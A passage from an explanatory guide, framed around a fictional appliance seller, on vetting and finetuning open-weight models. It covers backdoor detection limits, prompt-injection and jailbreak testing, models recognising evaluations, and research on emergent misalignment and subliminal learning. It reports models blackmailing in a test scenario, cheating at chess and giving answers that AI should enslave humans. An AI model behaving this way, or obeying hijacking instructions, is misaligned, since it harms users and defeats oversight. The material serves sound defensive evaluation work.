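The share of flagged models that are compromised depends heavily on where the models came from. If Brackwell were scanning models from a source where 1 in 10 was compromised, about 91 percent of the flagged models would be compromised. Lowering the false alarm rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent would also raise the original 8 percent to about 47 percent. To have reasonable confidence that a scanner's false alarm rate is below 1 percent, researchers would need to scan about 300 clean models without a false alarm, far more than Microsoft's 13.

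A clean result in this example reduces the chance of a backdoor from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10,000. But this holds only if the scanner detects every kind of backdoor equally well. If half of the compromised models contained kinds of backdoor it could not detect, its overall detection rate would be 45 percent, and a clean result would reduce the chance only to about 1 in 1,800.

Most current scans look for a phrase that suddenly changes the model's behaviour, so they are weaker at detecting behaviour that depends on a subject, a task or the meaning of a conversation. They are also poor at finding ordinary mistakes, such as a made-up return period. A scan of the downloaded model cannot find behaviour that appears only after finetuning.

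A scan also can't establish intent. Reese and colleagues describe "natural" trojans, exploitable shortcuts that a model learns by accident. An image model might learn to associate cows with grass because its training pictures usually showed them together. If Brackwell finds a phrase that makes its candidate approve every refund, it should reject the model or fix the problem, but it shouldn't assume someone planted the phrase.

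### A limit on what any scan can guarantee

Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that some backdoors are undetectable in a precise sense. Suppose that a test *T* outputs 1 when it considers a model backdoored. A backdoor is undetectable if, for every test that runs in a feasible amount of time, the difference

| Pr[*T*(clean model) = 1] − Pr[*T*(backdoored model) = 1] |

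is negligible. In other words, no practical test does noticeably better than guessing.

The proofs assume a dishonest trainer and the security of standard cryptography. One result, which relies on the difficulty of forging digital signatures, applies to any machine learning model, but only when the tester can do no more than give the model inputs and see its outputs. Under those conditions, behavioural tests alone cannot guarantee that a model has no planted behaviour, however many prompts the tester tries.

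In the other result, the tester can inspect everything, including the weights and training data. The result covers certain methods, much simpler than today's language models, that learn from randomly generated features of the data. It therefore rules out a scan that works on every kind of model, but it does not prove that a backdoor in a language model can always escape a weight scan.

Despite both results, scanners can still find less carefully hidden backdoors, as several did in the tests above. The proofs also don't weaken controls outside the model. If Brackwell's refund system refuses any payment over $100, a backdoor in the assistant cannot change that limit.

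In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proved a more hopeful result for backdoors that enter a model only through the labels in its training data (the replies paired with each input). If ordinary training can teach a model to recognize the trigger, a defender can use the same training to learn the rule for recognizing it, with no more labelled examples than the attacker used. This rules out cryptographic hiding for many backdoors that researchers study, but not for those an attacker installs by other means, such as setting the weights directly.

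Kaneko's result is about reconstructing a backdoor's trigger rule, not discovering that the backdoor exists. The defender must already have examples of inputs that trigger it. Brackwell would have no such examples when deciding whether to adopt a model, though it might find some in its logs after a series of suspicious refunds.

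## Testing a model's behaviour before adoption

Brackwell has to give the model tasks and check the results to find out whether it states the right return period and refuses refunds it shouldn't pay, because a weight scan can't show this. It should run these tests with the assistant's actual standing instructions, but on copies of the order database and refund system, so that mistakes don't change real orders or issue real refunds.

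### What to test

| Kind of test | What Brackwell might try | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Capability benchmark | A public test of following instructions | A score well below the publisher's |
| Own tasks | Old support conversations | A wrong answer or a refund outside policy |
| Jailbreaks | A disguised request for another customer's address | The assistant gives the address |
| Needless refusals | A question about sharpening a kitchen knife | The assistant refuses to answer |
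| Prompt injection | An order note containing instructions to the assistant | The assistant obeys the note |
| Code security | A request for a database query, if the model will write code | Code that an attacker could exploit |
| Bias and slant | The same refund request under different names | Different decisions |

Publishers choose which benchmark scores to advertise, and a model's training data may have included questions from public tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) compared its own results for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, with those DeepSeek had reported. The model was about level with American models released two months earlier on DeepSeek's benchmarks, but on CAISI's, which included unpublished tests, it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick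 the ones that made the model look bad.

CAISI also reproduces some of the publisher's scores to check its own set-up. Brackwell should do the same, since a wrong chat template can make a good model look poor. The wording of the prompt can also affect scores. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model's mathematics scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without a prompt supplied by its publisher, Z.ai.

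Brackwell's old conversations are a better guide to how the model will do the job. Brackwell could set aside 500 of its 60,000 conversations for testing and keep them out of the finetuning data, because a model that has trained on a conversation may repeat the answer. Staff should write down the correct outcome of each conversation before the test instead of copying what the human agent did, since human agents make mistakes.

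Refusal tests should include harmless requests as well as harmful ones, or a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 on 250 requests of each kind. When the weights were run on another company's servers, the model refused 86.5 percent of the unsafe requests and 4 percent of the harmless ones. Moonshot's own service refused 70 percent of the harmless requests, mostly because a separate filter blocked them. An adopter who tested only that service would have overestimated how often the model itself refuses harmless requests.

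Prompt injection matters most when an assistant has tools, because the assistant could then do more than give a silly answer. Brackwell's, for example, could pay out money. CAISI uses the term "agent hijacking" for cases where instructions hidden in an email or document lead an assistant to act against its user's interests.

### A red-team exercise from prompts to cost

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes how the security company tested whether irrelevant details in a model's instructions affected the security of the code it wrote. Researchers wrote 50 coding tasks and combined each with 121 versions of the instructions. They ran every combination five times, because a model can answer the same prompt differently, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model.

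A second language model, the judge, scored each answer from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A person then scored 85 randomly chosen answers on the same scale. The judge identified vulnerable code with 91 percent accuracy.

A judge that is wrong 9 percent of the time is accurate enough to compare two fairly high failure rates, but Brackwell is looking for rare failures. In 1,500 tests, the judge would make 135 mistakes, probably more than the number of real failures. Staff should read every answer the judge flags and a sample of those it passes. For refunds, Brackwell can skip the judge and check whether the test system recorded a payment.

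CAISI's private hijacking test, HijackEval, is a better template for testing an assistant that uses tools. The model works in a simulated office with invented emails, calendar entries and documents, some of which contain an attacker's instructions. CAISI counts a hijacking if the model completes even part of the attacker's task.

CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks on GLM-5.2, covering four attacker tasks and the three places where instructions could be hidden. It chose the best attack for each combination on one set of examples and measured its success on another, because an attack that succeeded by chance would have looked effective if both steps had used the same examples. CAISI also ran software that repeatedly devised new attacks against GLM-5.2, since a model that resists every published attack may still be vulnerable to a new one.

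Neither organization sets a pass mark. CAISI compares models with one another, and CrowdStrike compares instructions with and without the added details. An adopter should set its own limits before seeing results, when nobody is yet attached to a candidate. Brackwell might set a limit of 1 percent of conversations for wrong answers about delivery times, but allow no refunds outside its policy in 1,500 attempts.

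Running the prompts is cheap. DeepSeek's listed prices for V4 Pro in spring 2026 were $1.74 per million input tokens and $3.48 per million output tokens. If each of CrowdStrike's prompts had 200 tokens and each answer had 2,000, 30,250 answers would cost about $220 at those prices. Using a model to judge each answer, with 3,000 input tokens and 200 output tokens, would add about $180 at the same prices. If the person who checked 85 answers spent ten minutes on each, the checking took about 14 hours and probably cost more than all the computing. Brackwell will probably spend most of its budget on staff who write realistic cases and read the results.

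Several free tools can run the tests. Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, runs a model through a set of tasks and records and scores the results. Both CAISI and Agarwal used it. NVIDIA's garak tries known attacks on a model, and Red Hat includes it in its own safety tools for businesses. Microsoft's PyRIT helps red-teamers automate their attacks, and VentureBeat also lists DeepTeam. These tools save programming time, but Brackwell's staff still have to write the most important test cases themselves, such as those covering its refund policy.

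### What the CAISI evaluations found

CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has published the fullest public evaluations of open-weight models. Its four evaluations cover different subjects, and only two include results on hijacking and jailbreaking.

| Models tested | Main comparison models | Agent hijacking | Jailbreaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 (September 2025) | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | R1-0528 was 12 times as likely as US frontier models to follow malicious instructions | R1-0528 answered 94% of malicious requests, against 8% for US models |
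| DeepSeek V4 Pro (May 2026) | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | Not covered | Not covered |
| GLM-5.2 (July 2026) | GPT-5.5, recent Opus models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 | No public attack succeeded | Jailbreaks often made answers to malicious requests less detailed |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | GLM-5.2, leading US models | Not covered | Not covered |

The 2025 results are now mainly of historical interest, because DeepSeek has since replaced the models tested. In the simulated tests, hijacked assistants sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. CAISI announced the results with a statement from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The findings covered three models from one company, which is too narrow a basis for that conclusion.

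GLM-5.2, also Chinese, did much better. It withstood more rounds of newly devised attacks than the other open-weight models, though fewer than the closed American ones. The difference from DeepSeek's earlier results is a good reason to test each model instead of judging it by its country. CAISI also published this result even though it favoured a Chinese model, which is some evidence that its tests are fair.

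The comparison with American models needs some care because CAISI tested the closed models with their companies' extra filters and the open-weight models without any, as an adopter would run them by default. The results therefore show how complete products compare, but not whose training was better. Brackwell could add its own filters and retest the assistant.

CAISI tested each model with 30 malicious hacking requests, using whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on that model. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests, with or without a jailbreak. But it refused none of the ten technical tasks that involved building working attacks on software without an openly malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

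These last two results matter more for national policy than for Brackwell's choice, because someone who wants GLM-5.2's help with an attack can download the model whether or not Brackwell adopts it. Brackwell should still care whether customers can get its assistant to produce something embarrassing or dangerous, which it can test directly.

The joint evaluation of Kimi K3 by the British and American institutes (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) is almost entirely about national policy. The institutes measured how well the model could carry out cyberattacks. On 41 tasks based on flaws in the Chrome browser's software, it never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so on an average of 20 tasks. It completed the whole of a simulated attack on a company's network in one of ten attempts. These results could help a government decide how urgently companies need better defences, but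 they don't show how well Kimi K3 resists hijacking.

The V4 Pro evaluation is more useful to an adopter, even though it doesn't cover security. It shows a gap between the publisher's scores and CAISI's, and that price per token doesn't reliably predict the cost of a job. V4 Pro's output tokens were cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini's, but its total cost ranged from 53 percent less to 41 percent more, depending on the benchmark. A model with a lower price per token can cost more overall if it needs more tokens to reach the same answer.

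### Political slant in answers

Slant is harder to test than refusals because a slanted answer can sound polite and confident. Slant also varies with the language of the question. In CAISI's 2025 tests, DeepSeek V3.1 repeated misleading Chinese government positions in 5 percent of its English answers and 12 percent of its Chinese ones, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. The figure for American models was 2 to 3 percent.

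*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) found that, of eight models that answered sensitive questions about China factually in English, six refused or changed the subject when asked in Chinese. One of them, GLM-Z1, would have earned full marks on an English-only test because it answered all 32 English questions accurately, but it refused to discuss Tiananmen and Hong Kong in Chinese.

Test results can also depend on where the model runs. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested 19 models on 50 well-founded claims critical of China. DeepSeek V4 Pro complied 55 percentage points less often than it did with benign political claims, and Kimi K3 complied 64 points less often. But Moonshot's own service had blocked 55 of the 200 prompts before Kimi K3 could answer, using a filter that a company running the weights itself would not have. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026)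 found that DeepSeek-R1's answers about China differed from those of a mostly Western set of models, but that answers from a version hosted by Amazon did not.

Taiwan's status can matter even to an appliance seller like Brackwell, because a customer could ask where a rice cooker was made, and the answer might be Taiwan. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), all six Chinese models failed a test on Taiwan's status, and Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek R1 scored zero out of ten in both English and Chinese. Brackwell could include a few questions about Taiwan in its tests, in every language its customers use.

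### Insecure code and political subjects

CrowdStrike's exercise suggested that political training might affect a model's non-political work. DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19 percent of cases when its instructions included no added details, compared with 16 percent for a Western open-weight model, according to Lawfare. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose to 27.2 percent when the instructions said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet.

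CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50 percent, but it is 43 percent, or about 8 percentage points. Each version of the instructions produced 250 answers, so the Tibet version had about 20 more vulnerable answers than the baseline rate would predict. With 121 versions, a few would look worse by chance. But CrowdStrike found several statistically significant differences, and those it names involved Tibet, Uyghurs and the Falun Gong spiritual movement, a pattern that is harder to explain by chance.

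The model also refused 45 percent of requests to write code for Falun Gong. Its written reasoning sometimes contained a detailed plan for the task, followed by a one-line refusal. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded weights without any outside filter, so the refusals came from the model itself.

TechSpot's *DeepSeek AI's code quality depends on who it's for* mentions the possibility that DeepSeek deliberately trained the model to sabotage certain groups with insecure code. CrowdStrike thinks this is unlikely. It suggests instead that training the model to follow the Chinese government's positions taught it to associate these groups with bad things, and that this association spread to its code. Researchers call this kind of spread emergent misalignment.

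Tom's Hardware earlier reported that the flaw rate in the research rose to 42.1 percent when the code was for an Islamic State project, which supports the idea of a broader association. Almost every government opposes Islamic State, so a model could have learned to treat it as bad without any special Chinese training.

The Decoder and TechSpot report another theory, that the model learned from less code, or lower-quality code, connected with some regions. This might explain the results for Tibet, but it is less convincing for Falun Gong, which is a movement rather than a place with its own software industry.

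The cause could also be ordinary sensitivity to small changes in the prompt. *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (2026) found that changing a single character in a prompt could turn secure code into vulnerable code. That sensitivity alone would not explain why the damage clustered around certain subjects. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) found that varying the description of the user produced no systematic pattern of security flaws in code from gpt-oss-120b or Gemini 2.5. The number of flaws found in gpt-oss-120b's code ranged from 34 to 71 per description, with 48 for the neutral version.

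Finally, the effect may not be robust. *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, a post on the forum LessWrong by the user gersonkroiz, describes a failed attempt to reproduce it with a collaborator. The two had no background in security, and CrowdStrike had left out details they might have needed. Their judge also rated 85 percent of the model's code as vulnerable even without political details, which left little room for the rate to rise.

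Brackwell should compare candidates only on the same tasks with the same judge, because baseline figures depend heavily on the tasks and scoring. An automated checker flagged about 6 issues per 100 answers from gpt-oss-120b. CrowdStrike's judge flagged 19 percent of DeepSeek-R1's answers, and gersonkroiz's judge flagged 85 percent. *Rethinking Security in LLM Code Generation through Real-World Risk Scenarios* (2026) reports that more than 56 percent of the code from each of eight models was vulnerable on tasks with realistic complications, such as unclear requirements.

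CrowdStrike's method is easy to reuse. Brackwell can take one refund request, change only the customer's name, city or employer, and see whether the model's decision changes. Because these details should make no difference, the test can reveal a bias even when nobody knows the right failure rate.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose Brackwell's candidate passes all 1,500 refund tests. Its true failure rate may still be above zero. If the model fails a fraction *p* of such requests, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests is:

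(1 − *p*)ⁿ

To find the highest failure rate reasonably consistent with a clean result, Brackwell can look for the *p* that would give a clean result only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05). For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

This is the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate. For 1,500 clean tests it is 3 / 1,500, or 0.2 percent.

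| Clean tests | Upper bound | Failures this allows in 10,000 similar requests |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 1,500 | 0.2% | 20 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The bound means that a model with a failure rate above 0.2 percent would have had less than a 5 percent chance of passing every test, not that there is a 95 percent chance that the model is safe. Some researchers use a slightly stricter calculation. In Agarwal's audit, Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed none of the bad behaviour in 100 runs of a blackmail scenario. The published upper limit is 3.6 percent instead of 3 percent because the interval leaves 2.5 percent at each end.

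The same reasoning applies to CAISI's result that no public attack hijacked GLM-5.2. Four attacker tasks and three hiding places make 12 combinations. Zero hijackings would put the hijacking rate only below about 22 percent if each combination was tested once, and below 0.25 percent if each was tested 100 times.

The tests must also be independent. If Brackwell writes 100 refund requests in 15 wordings each, it has 1,500 tests, but a model that handles one wording correctly will probably handle the other 14. The true bound could be closer to 3 percent than 0.2 percent. If the judge detects only 80 percent of failures, the bound also rises, from 0.2 to 0.25 percent.

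The calculation assumes that the tests are a random sample of the requests the assistant will face. Old support conversations are a fair sample of ordinary customers' requests, but not of attackers'. If the model had a backdoor whose trigger phrase only one customer in ten million would use by chance, the failure rate for ordinary customers could be far below the 0.2 percent bound. But someone who knew the phrase could still get an improper refund every time.

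Attackers without a backdoor can keep trying. If each attempt has a 0.2 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 500 independent attempts succeeds is about 63 percent, so CAISI recommends measuring success over several attempts. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025) warns that open-weight models are also vulnerable to attacks spread over several messages, which single-question tests would miss. VentureBeat reports that in one public challenge, people made 1.8 million attacks on 22 models, and every model failed at least once. Brackwell should assume that somebody will eventually fool its assistant, and keep the $100 limit in the refund system.

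The bound also applies only to the exact weights and settings that Brackwell tested. CAISI tested a compressed version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai appeared to use that version itself, and checked that compression had not noticeably harmed its performance. In Agarwal's tests of the blackmail scenario, Kimi K3 misbehaved in 4 percent of runs on Moonshot's service with written reasoning turned on, and in 22 to 26 percent on another company's servers with reasoning turned off and no filter. The two set-ups differed in several ways, so it is unclear which difference mattered most. Brackwell will also need to test the assistant again after finetuning.

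### Models that recognize tests

A model that can tell a test from real work could behave better during the test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a mix of test transcripts and real conversations and asked which were which. The models' AUC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The four open-weight models scored between 0.78 and 0.81.

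Smaller models are worse at telling tests from real requests. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters and found that 24 did better than chance. The best scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. Some models were mostly recognizing the layout of a benchmark. The paper also used another researcher's prompts, in which tests and real requests each came in both benchmark and casual styles. On these, the best score fell to 0.622, and several models did no better than chance.

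These experiments show what models can recognize when asked, but not that they think about it unprompted or act differently as a result. Nayan and colleagues looked for a change in behaviour by adding a sentence to harmful requests. On average, 35 models complied with 18 percent of the original requests, 13.2 percent when told that a grader would assess the answer, and 12.2 percent when told that the situation was real. Because compliance was lowest when the situation was described as real, the models were not simply behaving better because they were being graded. Still, telling a model that it is being tested could make it look about five percentage points safer than it is.

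Agarwal found that Kimi K3 often wrote that it was being tested. It did so in all 100 runs that Agarwal read by hand, naming the exact test, "agentic misalignment", in 42 and mentioning Anthropic, whose researchers had designed it, in 53. The model's training data probably included material about the test, which is a good reason for Brackwell to write its own scenarios. With reasoning turned off, Kimi K3 recognized the blackmail test in 91 percent of runs but still misbehaved in about a quarter of them.

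A model may detect that it is being tested without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activity of six open-weight models distinguished test prompts from real ones, with AUC scores above 0.7. Counting mentions can still help identify unrealistic tests. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the publisher compared how often its model, Beam, mentioned being tested during safety tests and during real use. The rates were similar except in the jailbreak test, so that test was probably the least realistic.

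Brackwell can make its tests harder to recognize by building them from real conversations. Li and colleagues describe removing the last reply from a real conversation and having the candidate model write a new one. This works well for ordinary requests, but Brackwell's old conversations may contain few attacks. To test how the candidate handles attacks, Brackwell could insert a suspicious order note into an otherwise real conversation, keeping the customer's spelling mistakes and the usual order details. It could then mix these conversations with untouched ones and ask the candidate which are tests. If the candidate can't tell, its behaviour in the tests is a better guide to how it will treat customers.

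## How a model's behaviour changes when the adopter finetunes it

Brackwell's tests so far cover its candidate only as downloaded. Finetuning adjusts the weights much as pretraining did, but now to make the human agents' replies in the old support conversations more probable. The training software tries to minimize

loss = −Σ log *p*(reply | conversation so far)

over all the training conversations. Nothing in this sum measures whether the model still refuses to give out another customer's address. If an adjustment improves the replies and also weakens refusals, the software makes it anyway.

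Brackwell can let the software adjust every weight, which is full finetuning, or use a cheaper method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA leaves each original block of weights, *W*₀, unchanged and adds the product of two much thinner blocks, *B* and *A*:

*W* = *W*₀ + (α / *r*) × *B* × *A*

The rank, *r*, sets how thin the new blocks are, and α sets how strongly they affect the model's output. For a block of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, full finetuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 trains 65,536, or 0.4 percent as many. Such a small addition can still change behaviour unrelated to the training data.

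### Harmless data can weaken refusals

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) finetuned two chat models on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. On 330 harmful instructions, the share of answers with the worst harmfulness rating rose from 5.5 to 31.8 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3 to 16.1 percent for Llama 2. Mixing 250 examples of safe behaviour into the Alpaca data lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's share to 21.8 percent, but 1,000 examples worked no better.

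Those models are long out of date, but the problem persists. In *Watch Your Steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2026) mainly studied compromised models, but also finetuned two untouched Llama models for comparison. The table shows each untouched model's jailbreak rate, which is the share of harmful requests it complied with.

| Finetuning data | Subject | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
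| None | | 4.4% | 13.9% |
| AlpacaGPT4 | General instructions | 11.0% | 10.6% |
| PubMedQA | Medical research | 22.5% | 8.8% |
| OpenMathInstruct | Mathematics | 24.2% | 19.8% |
| CodeAlpaca | Programming | 42.7% | 32.6% |

The larger model got worse on all four datasets, and its rate rose almost tenfold after training on programming. The smaller model improved slightly on two. An adopter therefore can't assume that a result for one model applies to another in the same family. The standard run used 64,000 training examples, close to Brackwell's 60,000 conversations.

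In a larger experiment, *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 138 finetuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. With LoRA, training on Alpaca caused a rise of this size in all 21 versions of the seven main models, while training on mathematics problems and medical exam questions mostly left refusals intact. Full finetuning weakened refusals more. Llama 3.1 8B originally complied with 0.7 percent of harmful requests. After training on general or programming instructions, it complied with 34 to 59 percent when finetuned with LoRA and 54 to 84 percent when fully finetuned.

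The results of finetuning also vary by chance. Cao and colleagues repeated each run with three random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples. Results for the same model and data typically differed by 5 points, and in one case by 26. If Brackwell finetunes its model again on the same conversations, it could get a noticeably different assistant.

Mathematics data may not be as safe as these results suggest. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that finetuning Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, substantially damaged its refusals, whereas Cao and colleagues found them intact after finetuning the same model on the same problem set. Cao and colleagues trained on only 1,600 examples, so longer or more aggressive training might explain the difference. Gloaguen and colleagues' result for mathematics, from a much longer run, fits that explanation but doesn't prove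 it.

### Why the refusals weaken

A model could stop refusing because it no longer distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, or because it still distinguishes them but refuses less often. Qi and colleagues had suggested forgetting as a possible cause. To test this, Cao and colleagues trained probes to recognize harmful requests in each original model's internal activity, then applied the same probes to the finetuned versions. They measured how far apart the two kinds of request were:

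*d*′ = (average score for harmful requests − average score for harmless requests) / typical spread of the scores

At the last token of the request, every finetuned model kept at least 97 percent of the original separation, including one that complied with 92 percent of harmful requests. But at the last token of the chat template, just before the model begins its answer, the models whose refusals had weakened kept a median of 38 percent of the separation, compared with 87 percent for the others.

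The models evidently still contained information about which requests were harmful, but finetuning seems to disturb the step that turns this information into a refusal. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) proposes a similar mechanism and argues that it explains why refusals are easy to lose but possible to recover. There is strong evidence that the two changes occur together, but a probe can show only that a model's activity contains some information, not that the model uses it.

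Finetuning on harmless data can also weaken safety in models that handle more than text. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports this in models that process sound. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), image generators produced more unsafe images after finetuning on safe images alone.

None of these experiments used customer support data. Brackwell's agents have turned down thousands of refund requests, so training on their replies might make the assistant better at refusing those. But the conversations probably contain few requests for help with fraud or for a stranger's address, and Brackwell has no reason to expect the assistant to keep refusing such requests after finetuning.

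### Narrow training can cause broad misbehaviour

Emergent misalignment, which CrowdStrike suggested as an explanation for DeepSeek-R1's insecure code, is a different problem. The standard experiment is in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), by Betley, Warncke and colleagues, who first released their findings in February 2025. They finetuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw but didn't mention it. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to 20 percent of a set of questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Some answers recommended violence or said that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions, while a finetuned version of the newer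 GPT-4.1 gave them about half the time.

Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user in the training examples had asked for it, for example to teach a class. Betley and colleagues concluded that both the content of the answers and the apparent intent behind them mattered. The insecure-code models usually kept refusing openly harmful requests, so an adopter that retested only refusals could miss the change.

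Other researchers have produced the effect by finetuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or incorrect advice about car maintenance. They have found it in open-weight models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. It also appears in models that had only been pretrained before this finetuning, so a publisher's safety training can't be the sole cause.

It is harder to say how common the effect is. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, point out that most studies use a small set of questions, sometimes fewer than ten, and that the rates depend on the judge and on where researchers set the threshold for a bad answer. A model that has only become less capable can also look misaligned. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the effect but found it sensitive to minor features of the training data. A few good examples seemed at first to correct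 a misaligned model almost immediately, but this depended largely on the length of the answers. When the lengths were matched, the models could switch repeatedly between good and bad behaviour.

Domingues and colleagues' own tests offer some reassurance that narrow finetuning does not cause misalignment unless the training answers are bad. They finetuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets known to cause misalignment. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained models on the same prompts with good answers, and those models showed almost no misalignment.

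Brackwell should worry about what its human agents wrote. If a former manager had told staff to invent reasons for denying valid refunds, thousands of replies might be deceptive, and a model trained on them might become deceptive about other things. A few bad replies would be less worrying. Betley and colleagues cite one study in which at least 75 percent of the code examples had to be insecure before the effect appeared, though that figure may not apply to other kinds of data. Most of the datasets were also at least partly written by models, so it is unclear how easily real conversations would cause the effect.

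Researchers have not agreed on an explanation. One theory is that a model already contains something like a malicious character, learned from its original training text, and that finetuning on bad answers makes it more active. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) provides direct evidence for this. It identifies a pattern of internal activity that existed before finetuning. Suppressing this pattern throughout training reduced the misalignment rate from 27.7 percent to zero, and adding it to a model that had never been finetuned raised the rate to as much as 45.4 percent. But *An Emergent Mirage* found only limited evidence of stable internal signs of misalignment, and Domingues and colleagues note that the competing theories are hard to compare because each rests on different models and data.

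The choice of base model may matter as well as the data. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues were able to use a model's internal activity before narrow finetuning to predict some of the differences in its behaviour afterwards. If that holds more widely, two candidates that did equally well in Brackwell's tests could behave differently after being finetuned on the same conversations.

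### Traits can pass through unrelated data

Brackwell could read its training conversations to look for deceptive replies. Reading is less useful against subliminal learning, in which one model picks up a trait from data written by another, even though the data seems unrelated to the trait.

In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) told a "teacher" model, GPT-4.1 nano, to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed outputs containing anything other than numbers and punctuation, then finetuned a "student", another copy of GPT-4.1 nano, on 10,000 of the remaining lists. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12 percent of the time before finetuning and more than 60 percent of the time afterward. Finetuning on numbers from a teacher with no such instruction had no comparable effect.

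Misalignment passed from teacher to student in the same way. The teacher was a GPT-4.1 model trained on insecure code, and the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its output. Students trained on the remaining numbers gave misaligned answers about 10 percent of the time, compared with less than 1 percent for students of well-behaved teachers. When the teacher instead wrote solutions to school mathematics problems, the rate was about 8 percent, even though the researchers had discarded every wrong answer and anything that looked suspicious.

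The teacher and student generally have to share a base model. Cloud and colleagues found no reliable transfer between GPT-4.1 nano and Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass traits to each other, and they reportedly started from the same weights. The researchers also proved a theorem that helps explain this, and its simplest case takes only a few steps. Suppose that both models start with the same weights and that training moves the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ*ₜ*. The teacher's outputs then change by about *J*Δ*ₜ*, where *J* lists how much each output responds to each weight. If the student learns to imitate those outputs by reducing the squared difference, its weights move by

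Δ*ₛ* = η *J*ᵀ*J*Δ*ₜ*

where η is a small positive number. Multiplying the two movements together shows whether they point in a similar direction:

Δ*ₜ* · Δ*ₛ* = η |*J*Δ*ₜ*|² ≥ 0

A square cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the outputs are about. The argument requires both models to start with the same weights, because otherwise the gap between their outputs would not come from Δ*ₜ* alone. The theorem covers one small step, so it shows why a trait can pass to the student but not how strongly it will pass in a full training run.

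Later studies differ on how robust subliminal learning is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect vanished with full finetuning, generally disappeared when the model's standing instructions differed between training and testing, and was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) corrected the last result by choosing a suitable learning rate for each rank, and found that the smallest adapters transmitted traits most strongly. After training on 25,800 lists from a teacher model with a preference for cats, a student with a rank-1 adapter named the cat as its favourite animal 87 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for a fully finetuned student. Full finetuning could also transmit traits, but it needed far more data.

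Neither full finetuning nor LoRA is safer in every respect, which complicates Brackwell's choice of method. Full finetuning harmed refusals more in Cao and colleagues' experiments, while LoRA makes subliminal learning stronger.

The traits a student model picks up from its teacher can be more serious than a favourite animal. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a student on number lists from a teacher that cheated at computer chess. The student tried to cheat in 58.3 percent of games, up from 10.9 percent before training. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) found that unsafe behaviour by AI agents rose by 20 to 34 percentage points after training on filtered data, though results varied widely between runs.

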